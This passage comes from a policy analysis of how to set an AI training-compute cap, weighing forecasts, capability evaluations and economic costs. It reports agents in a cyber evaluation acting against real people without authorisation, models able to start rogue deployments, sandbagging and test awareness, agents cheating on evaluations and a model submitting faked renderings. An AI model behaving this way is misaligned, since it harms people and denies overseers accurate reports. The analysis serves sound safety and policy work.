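The AI Futures Project holds the view that, if correct, would most weaken the case for a cap. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that companies could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define that level roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

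If Larsen and colleagues are right, the pretrained models needed to automate AI research already exist, so a cap on new training runs comes too late at any level, including MIRI's 10^24 FLOP. The only parts of MIRI's draft that would hinder automation are the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training and the restrictions on research.

Post-training has already greatly improved a pretrained model, as OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o3 showed. Models have also improved quickly at parts of research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects that AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

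Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Previously, even the team member who expected one soonest had put only a 50 per cent chance on its arrival before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. They calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level reached five months earlier than in their AI 2027 scenario.

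That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it doesn't apply directly to a world with a cap. Companies are expected to keep buying chips and training larger models in 2027, and some of the progress in the forecast may depend on their doing so. The forecast also relies heavily on one report whose best evidence is secret. It moved by a year or more because of that report, and could move back.

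Present models are unreliable at ordinary professional work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. METR found in March that even when code changes by recent AI agents passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, project maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

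These failures are relevant to Larsen and colleagues' view because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on well-specified tasks of this kind. Choosing which experiments to run, or noticing that a promising result is an accident, is much harder to grade, so post-training may improve such judgement more slowly. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

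Sceptics have also been wrong, though. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In February, Kwa published a simple model in which AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. A government that relied on such forecasts to set a cap would have assumed several more years of human-paced research than Lifland and colleagues now expect.

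## What evaluations can say about where to draw the line

Forecasts of automated AI research have been wrong by years, so a government might prefer to base its cap on evaluations, which are structured tests of what models can already do. If testers could find the least training compute at which a model shows a dangerous ability, negotiators could set the cap some distance below it.

### From test results to a number

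The procedure starts with a list of abilities that no permitted model should have. Testers then collect models with known training compute, spread between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. They try hard to elicit each ability from each model, using good scaffolds, generous inference compute and some fine-tuning. C_shown is the lowest training compute of any tested model that shows a listed ability.

While the cap is in force, the same ability will become cheaper to reach. People will enhance finished models in ways the testers missed, which may be worth a factor of E in training compute, and training will become g times as efficient each year. A cap that has to last t years should therefore be no higher than

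cap = C_shown / (E × g^t)

Suppose that a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP shows the ability, that later enhancements have the same effect as 5 times more compute, and that efficiency grows sixfold a year for two years. The cap would then be 3 × 10^26 divided by 180 (5 × 36), or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than twice MIRI's cap, although MIRI chose its number by judgement. The agreement is partly luck, because changing any one assumption changes the result a lot.

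| Assumption changed | New value | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Smallest model showing the ability | 10^26 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Smallest model showing the ability | 10^27 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Later enhancement | None | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Later enhancement | 20 times | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 3 times | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 20 times | 1.5 × 10^23 |
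| Time the cap must last | 6 months | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Time the cap must last | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Time the cap must last | 4 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If the period is fixed at two years, the cap is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with all the most favourable values in the table and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with all the least favourable. Someone could therefore use the same formula to defend either California's threshold or MIRI's lower one.

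Governments choose only one of these inputs, the time the cap must last. An agency that could revise the cap every six months could set it about fifteen times higher than one that needed two years to revise it. A treaty that required ratification for every change would have to start with a much lower cap.

The sixfold rate may also be too low. By the time testers find the ability in a model, other developers can train on that model's outputs. Scher's faster catch-up rate then applies, unless the agreement counts the first model's compute toward the new model's total, as Aguirre's rules do. At 20-fold a year, the cap in the example falls to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

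Gaps in training compute between the tested models add another source of error. If a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP passes a test for an ability and the next smaller one, trained with 10^26, fails, the ability may first appear anywhere between those two figures. A cautious negotiator would start from the lower figure, which makes the cap a third of what the higher one would give.

Testers could narrow the gaps by training their own series of models, using the same methods for each. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, so runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 would cost roughly $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Testers would have to train the models from smallest to largest and stop at the first dangerous result, because the largest might be the ones the cap is meant to prevent. Testing also has risks. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation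 had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation.

### Choosing the abilities

Some dangerous abilities are easy to test for. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. A tester can set up a target and see whether the model gets in.

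Automated research is harder to test for. Anthropic's threshold, as Cotra describes it, requires the company's progress to be twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with the automation of research plausibly the cause. This measures a whole company, including its staff and chips, rather than a model. The same model might take a company with many chips past the threshold and leave a smaller one well below it, so the threshold can't be converted into an amount of training compute. A cap would need a test that a single model can pass or fail, such as completing a research project of several weeks unaided.

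Even with a good test, someone has to decide how much of an ability is too much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. The cap therefore has to be below the models of early 2026 if it is meant to rule out starting a rogue deployment, but it can allow those models if it is only meant to rule out keeping one going through a serious shutdown effort.

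### Zero Energy

The strongest recent test result concerns hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", which is a simulated company network. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

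| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain difficult for models for much longer. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the Critical level.

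Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. But testing without safeguards is the right choice for setting a cap, because the cap has to work even if a careless developer, or a thief with a copy of the weights, runs a model without them.

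The change from no successes to all successes looks more sudden than it was. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares two of the same models on graded sets of challenges. On the Hard challenges, which involve real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On the Easy ones it rose from 14 to 63 per cent, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. A long attack fails if any step fails, so a moderate improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into likely success. If an attack has 30 independent steps, a model that completes each with 90 per cent reliability succeeds 4 per cent of the time, and one with 99 per cent reliability succeeds 74 per cent of the time. Graded tests are therefore more useful than long attacks for finding how much training compute a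 model needs before an ability begins to appear.

If the forbidden ability were breaking into a network like Zero Energy, the procedure would already require a cap below GPT-6 Astra's training compute. The size of the gap is unknown because OpenAI has not published that figure. Under the worked case's other assumptions, the cap would be 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP if training the model took 10^27 FLOP, and 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP if it took 10^26 FLOP.

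OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical but released it with safeguards. A government that shared OpenAI's view would regulate who can use such models and how, and reserve the cap for abilities that safeguards can't contain. That approach is harder to maintain once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI found that recent downloadable models trailed closed ones on its cyber tests by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. It warned that this gap might not predict how soon others would match the latest jumps.

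### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Each time it has agreed that the risk is low, but it has been much less satisfied with the evidence.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the argument relied too heavily on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. Some of the later evidence became available only after people had been using the model for months, so a regulator deciding whether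 to allow a training run could not have had it.

The August report covered newer models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined whether a model might pursue harmful aims of its own. Their best guess was that the catastrophic risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and on training meant to make the models behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

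For setting a compute cap, evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities is more useful than evidence that its safeguards work. A company's safeguards apply only to its own models, so they are little evidence that another company's model of the same size is safe. A finding that models of a certain size lack an ability is better evidence about other developers' models, though it goes out of date as methods improve.

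In November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of its August report said that the company's central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's own later estimate had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so no one could reliably tell which side of the threshold the company was on.

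Companies can also change such thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may be justified, since a threshold written for weaker models can turn out to be vague or to measure the wrong thing. But a cap that depended on a company's own definitions would change whenever the company revised them.

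### When testers run out of hard tasks

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. Testers record how long human experts take over each task and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a common form, the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

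A continuous measure like this could help set a cap without anyone building a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with 10^25 FLOP have a horizon of 10 hours and models trained with 10^26 have one of 40 hours. If the horizon keeps quadrupling with each tenfold increase in compute, 10^27 FLOP would give 160 hours, about a working month. A government that wanted no model to be able to do a month's research could then set the cap below 10^27 FLOP.

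h and β are hard to estimate unless the model fails a fair number of the tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take experts 16 hours and the model solves 18 of 20. The horizon is 144 hours if β is 1 and 48 hours if β is 2. If the model solves one more task, the estimate with β at 1 rises to 304 hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread subtle instructions and chose poorly what to measure in an open-ended task. The news site The Decoder also reported that METR said it could barely measure Claude Mythos.

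When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 three months later, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself, during ten working days of access. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessments because its task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate".

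Models keep improving while researchers build harder tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that time horizons on cyber tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its previous estimate of eight months. At the faster rate, the horizon more than doubles in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

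That estimate also came from attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens each. On an earlier range called The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million, and performance was still rising at that limit. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. With a lower token limit, the testers might have recorded no successes and concluded that the ability had not yet appeared.

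### Placing a result on the compute scale

The procedure also requires the training compute of each tested model, which outsiders don't know for most frontier models. Anthropic's August report refers to one of the main models it covers only as "Model 2". The closed models that institutes test most thoroughly are therefore the least useful for setting a cap in FLOP.

Downloadable models are a better source of data than closed ones. Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute from its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Testers can also fine-tune downloadable models freely, without a ten-day limit on access. A downloadable model with a dangerous ability would be a better starting point for a cap than a stronger closed model, though people would already have copies by the time testers found the ability.

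Even if every developer published its training compute, those figures alone wouldn't show where to set the cap, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in ability. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. Testers who had only Grok 4 would overestimate the compute needed for that performance by about five times. They need the most efficient developer's models, which may well be secret.

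Tests can show that a cap is too high, but they can't show that it is low enough. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP shows an ability, then that much compute is enough to produce it, and C_danger for that ability can't be higher. If another model trained with 10^26 FLOP lacks the ability, someone else may still produce it with the same compute and a better method.

### What a failed test leaves open

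Even for the model tested, failure is weak evidence of inability. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack on each attempt, it will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time, and the testers may report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Fifty attempts would cost about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

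A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, a cap would look safer than it is. AISI has compared ten ways to detect sandbagging. It has also shown that an agent inside a sealed test environment could work out the institute's name, infer who one of its human operators was and reconstruct some of the institute's research activities. Anthropic's August report lists hidden abilities and undetected awareness of testing among the limits of its argument. It also warns that abilities may change suddenly with scale, in which case a smooth extrapolation from smaller models would miss the jump.

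Evaluations can also overstate what a model can do. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs of long tasks. An agent that finds the answer in a badly secured file hasn't shown the ability the test was meant to measure. If testers count that as a success, the cap will be too low, unless the cheating is itself a dangerous ability, such as breaking out of a test environment. Testers have to read the records of each run to find out which it was.

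Some of these errors would shrink with more attempts, more inference compute and access to the model's internal workings. Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task is especially useful because it can reveal an ability that prompting alone misses. But testing today can't cover a scaffold or training method that someone invents next year, so that uncertainty has to go into E and g.

### The burden of proof

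Many test results will be inconclusive, so the agreement's default matters a great deal. An agreement could leave the cap where it is until someone shows that models under it are dangerous, and then lower it. Or it could start with a low cap and raise it only when someone shows that larger models would be safe.

A rule that lowers the cap when someone shows danger puts the burden of proof on evaluators and governments. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated treats individual models similarly, because the government would have to find a foreseeable and imminent risk before blocking one. The advantage is that nobody loses a useful model because of a speculative fear. Evaluators can also demonstrate a dangerous ability such as hacking quite convincingly, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

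Evaluations can prove a model dangerous only after someone has trained it, which is one of MIRI's reasons for starting with a low cap. Evaluators also depend on the developer for access and for permission to publish. METR had extensive access to Anthropic, yet much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR's about how to combine it. If inconclusive evidence leaves the cap unchanged, a developer loses nothing by withholding its most informative data.

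Under a rule that raises the cap only when someone shows that doing so is safe, developers bear the burden of proof, and secrecy counts against them. They would present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2024, AISI published a template for safety cases based on inability, which argue that a model can't do the harmful thing even if asked. MIRI's agreement comes close to this rule. OpenAI took a similar approach to its model Astra before release, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level and stepped up its security without waiting for proof.

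Nobody can test a model before training it, and a safety case for one model isn't enough to raise a cap. The higher cap would apply to every developer, including careless ones, so the safety case would have to cover any model that anyone could train with the permitted compute. Applied strictly, that standard is impossible to meet, and the cap would never rise. A workable approach would be to set a tolerable level of risk and assess how far tests can reduce the estimated risk.

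A simple calculation shows what tests would have to achieve. Suppose experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that models at the next level are dangerous, and that tests miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fail 5 per cent of safe ones. After a pass, the chance of danger is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4 per cent

Getting below 1 per cent would require tests that miss no more than about 9 per cent of dangerous models, and getting below 0.1 per cent would require tests that miss fewer than 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real miss rate, because there is no set of models known to be catastrophically dangerous to measure it on. Researchers can measure it for lesser abilities by training models to hide those abilities and seeing whether testers notice.

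When a mistake could be irreversible, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on those who want to take the larger step. That argument is strongest for abilities such as escaping human control, where a demonstration might itself be the catastrophe. It is weaker for hacking or fraud, where harm can be serious but limited, and where defenders also benefit from better models. An agreement could set different standards for different abilities, but a single FLOP cap would still have to meet the strictest one.

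The default also has to account for better training methods, because under a fixed cap they raise the permitted level of ability every year without anyone showing that the higher level is safe. To put the burden of proof on developers consistently, the agreement would lower the cap each year by the estimated gain in efficiency, and developers who wanted to stop the reductions would have to present evidence that the higher level of ability is safe.

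Either rule would work better if developers had to tell inspectors, in confidence, how much compute they used to train each tested model. With that figure for GPT-6 Astra, inspectors could use AISI's result to set an upper limit for a cap meant to exclude that ability.

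## What a lower cap would cost

If risk were the only concern, a lower cap would always be better. But each reduction also rules out additional useful models, and MIRI concedes that a cap set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". How much value is lost depends less on the level of the cap than on how the rule treats models that already exist.

### Three versions of the rule

Miotti's version is the harshest because it would withdraw existing models. With a cap at 10^24 FLOP, people would lose DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120B and almost everything stronger. At 10^25, they would keep those two but lose GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B. At 10^26, they would keep most of the Claude models released in 2026, and at 10^27 they would lose no model whose training compute is public.

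Users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it in June 2026, three days after its release, when the United States government forced Anthropic to make it unavailable because of a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that three days had been enough for many people to love the model and then miss it. It returned on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. Until then, users could fall back on other strong models. A treaty with a lower cap would take those away too, and companies that had built products on the banned models would have to rebuild them.

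MIRI's version tightly limits further training and research but leaves existing models in use, so users would lose only the better models that would have followed. At first, they would give up hardly more under a cap at 10^24 than under one at 10^25, because a new model under either would be worse than the models already on sale. They would give up much less under a cap at 10^26, since Anthropic has advanced the frontier with smaller runs.

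The least restrictive version of a lower cap would limit only new models. It would also give the least protection, because developers could keep post-training their largest existing models without limit. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 suggests how much post-training can add.

### What the newest models add

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of what a year of progress is worth to paying clients. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them freelance jobs in fields such as product design, architecture and animation. The median completion time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the professional's.

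| Date | Model | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If governments had frozen AI training in October 2025, clients would have missed most of this rise, but not all of it. The Decoder reports that the July tests used a critic loop, which a training freeze would have allowed. In this scaffold, a second agent reviews the work like a demanding client and the first agent revises it.

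The success rate also doesn't account for the cost of each success. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, gives a limit of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget on every project, each accepted result would cost about $930 ($150 divided by its success rate). On the same budget, each accepted result from Fable 5.2 would cost about $360, which is less than the mean price of a human freelancer but more than the median.

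Agents that finish under budget cost less than this, but the client still has to check the work. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which a judge could detect only by inspecting the 3D model's geometry.

The newest capability helps much less with ordinary tasks. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most coding and office work (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds no appreciable difference for most purposes, but regards the jump on the Remote Labor Index as proof that Fable 5.2 can do work that was previously impossible. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Opus 5.5 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and Fable 5.2 took more. If so, a cap at 10^26 would reduce performance on the index's hard projects from 41 to 21 per cent, but make little difference to everyday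 work.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) expect the value of frontier models to become even more concentrated. Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, so their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate. It covers eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance, law, cybersecurity, biology and AI systems that improve themselves. Much of the value that a cap would give up is in the last three, which are also the fields where people fear the most harm.

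### What customers pay

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. He expects prices to understate AI's value because competition from open-source models keeps prices low. For example, an hour-long task that would cost $30 from a person could cost about $0.30 from a coding agent.

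A negotiator can't tell from these growth rates what a cap would cost, because revenue rises both when models improve and when more people use them. A cap that left existing models in use would stop much of the improvement but not their adoption. Adoption might even speed up, because a company that trains less has more chips available to serve customers. Todd thought Anthropic couldn't sustain its growth in early 2026 partly because it lacked the chips to serve more of them.

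Lifland and colleagues' simplest proposal is a temporary pause during which companies might have to use all their compute to run models for customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research takes up about two thirds of a company's compute. If the rest already served customers, moving the research compute to them as well would roughly triple their capacity.

The premium for the best model also fades quickly. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Opus 5, which was cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, and the price competition Todd describes suggests that many customers accept such a lag. Customers who pay extra for the top model are therefore mostly paying to have an ability some months early. A lasting cap would cost more than that premium, because it would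 hold back the cheaper models that follow as well as the leading ones.

### What present models are worth if progress stops

ProMarket describes a framework that separates how much of a job AI can ultimately automate from how fast the technology spreads. Under a cap that froze capability, the share of a job that AI could automate would stop rising, but the technology would keep spreading for years. Estimates based on roughly present abilities therefore show what people would keep under MIRI's version of the rule and lose under Miotti's.

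Forecasts of AI's economic gains differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years, or about $200 billion a year in an economy of $28 trillion. Goldman Sachs projects a gain of 15 per cent over about ten years, worth some $4.5 trillion a year (collected in Cunningham, 2025). The bank examined 13 of 39 kinds of work activity across more than 900 occupations and concluded that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. Acemoglu also works task by task, but doubts that AI will manage the hard tasks.

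The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds a timetable for adoption, based on how quickly comparable technologies spread in the past. Its very preliminary estimate is that AI will reduce American federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. All three forecasts predate the models of 2026 and may understate what those models could do if companies adopted them fully.

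They also leave out benefits that nobody pays for. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* tracks consumer surplus, which is how much more a product is worth to its users than they pay for it. A free chatbot adds little to measured output however useful people find it, so withdrawing it would cause a larger loss than the national accounts would show.

### What further progress might be worth

Sceptical and optimistic economists disagree mainly about whether AI's present limits will last. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, an article for AI Frontiers, Shenk (2026) compares Acemoglu's figure with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by up to 18 per cent a year. In the forecasts he collected, AI adds between 0.1 and 30 per cent to annual growth. At the high end, Epoch AI points out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and that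 AI would capture much of this if it could do all their jobs.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models a choice similar to the one a cap poses. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them and copy itself. Sytsma modelled the years 2025 to 2045, running the model 1,000 times with different assumptions.

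| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean size of economy in 2045, no AI = 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Discounted at 8 per cent a year, Agent World's advantage up to 2045 is worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times America's yearly output, depending on how strongly a planner dislikes risk. If AI agents become able to copy themselves one year later, Sytsma's median estimate of the loss is 0.6 of a year's output, or about $1.4 trillion for each month of delay. The middle 90 per cent of his results run from 0.2 to 3.8 years' output. The most influential input is how many AI workers a given amount of compute can run, for which he allows a thousandfold range.

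Neither world matches a cap exactly. Present models already work partly on their own, so a world limited to them would probably do better than Tool World. Agent World assumes that its AI is safe, and MIRI's cap is meant to prevent systems of this kind, in which AI agents copy themselves. Sytsma estimates what such a system would be worth if it worked as intended, and he calls the safety benefit needed to justify giving it up "relatively modest".

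### How better methods change the cost

Under a fixed cap, much of the loss is a delay. If a useful ability takes C_value FLOP to train today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, developers can reach it within the cap after

years of delay = log(C_value / C_cap) / log g

The formula for how long a safety margin lasts has the same form, with C_danger in place of C_value. The table uses invented numbers: an ability that no existing model has takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, danger begins at ten times that, and efficiency grows sixfold a year.

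| Cap (FLOP) | Useful ability becomes possible | Danger becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Now | In 0.6 years |
| 10^26 | In 0.6 years | In 1.9 years |
| 10^25 | In 1.9 years | In 3.2 years |
| 10^24 | In 3.2 years | In 4.5 years |

Each tenfold cut in the cap postpones both dates by 1.3 years. With any cap below 10^27, people get the useful ability 1.3 years before the danger. A lower fixed cap therefore gives safety researchers more time before either arrives, but no more time between the two. If the cap fell as fast as efficiency rose, neither the danger nor the useful ability would ever arrive.

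Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 adds about 2.6 years of delay. By Sytsma's median estimate, that delay would cost the United States about one and a half years of output if the advanced AI turned out to be safe.

Smaller models can also cost more to run. On a test of whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its "high" setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at its maximum setting for almost the same score. Anthropic charges half as much per token for Opus 5.5, so it must have used nearly four times as many tokens. Extra thinking also stops helping at some point. At its own maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

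Ruiloba Portilla's ratio gives a rough estimate of when a smaller model stops saving compute. Training with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but matching the larger model takes 25 times as much inference compute. If each answer from the larger model takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, the figure for Llama 3.1-405B, the extra inference uses up the saving after about 4.7 billion answers. At 300 million answers a day, that takes about 16 days. From then on, customers pay for more chips and electricity to get the same work done under the lower cap.

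### Weighing the loss against the risk

The earlier inequality compared V, the value of a higher cap, with Δp × L, the added risk of catastrophe times its cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP costs the world $1 trillion a year and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points a year. If the catastrophe would cost $10,000 trillion, roughly a century of world output, the expected gain is 0.001 × $10,000 trillion, or $10 trillion a year, ten times the loss.

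| Input changed | New value | Yearly loss | Expected yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Value lost | $0.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Value lost | $17 trillion | $17 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Reduction in risk | 0.001 points | $1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Reduction in risk | 1 point | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Cost of catastrophe | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.001 trillion |

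The two alternative values for the loss roughly match Acemoglu's estimate for present AI and Sytsma's for a year's delay. The higher value is 85 times the lower, and only the higher one reverses the result. The reduction in risk could easily vary a thousandfold, and no test or historical record narrows that range much. When the catastrophe is something like human extinction, the size of this reduction determines the answer. With the other two numbers unchanged, a reduction of one in 10,000 a year is enough to justify the lower cap. For a harm of limited size, such as a $1 trillion cyberattack, the lower cap costs far more than it saves.

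A lower cap could also increase risk. Carlsmith worries that restraint can make the world less safe if it concentrates power, cedes ground to authoritarian governments or builds up an overhang. In that case the lower cap would lose value and add risk, so it would not be justified even if its economic cost were small.

Some people distrust any calculation based on a guessed probability. An adviser who thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the lower cap would achieve nothing and a 10 per cent chance that it would cut the yearly risk by one percentage point would get the same average, 0.1 points. The calculation would favour the lower cap even though the money would probably buy nothing. But estimates of the benefits also depend on unlikely extremes, so someone who ignores unlikely disasters should ignore unlikely booms too. In Sytsma's model, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster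 than Tool World on average, but only 2.6 points faster in the median run.

Adding up dollars also hides the difference between delaying a benefit and losing it. If a fixed cap postpones benefits worth $1 trillion a year by 2.6 years, the total loss is about $2.6 trillion, whereas extinction is permanent. But for patients who die waiting for a medicine, the loss is permanent too. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by 2.6 years would mean 260,000 more deaths.

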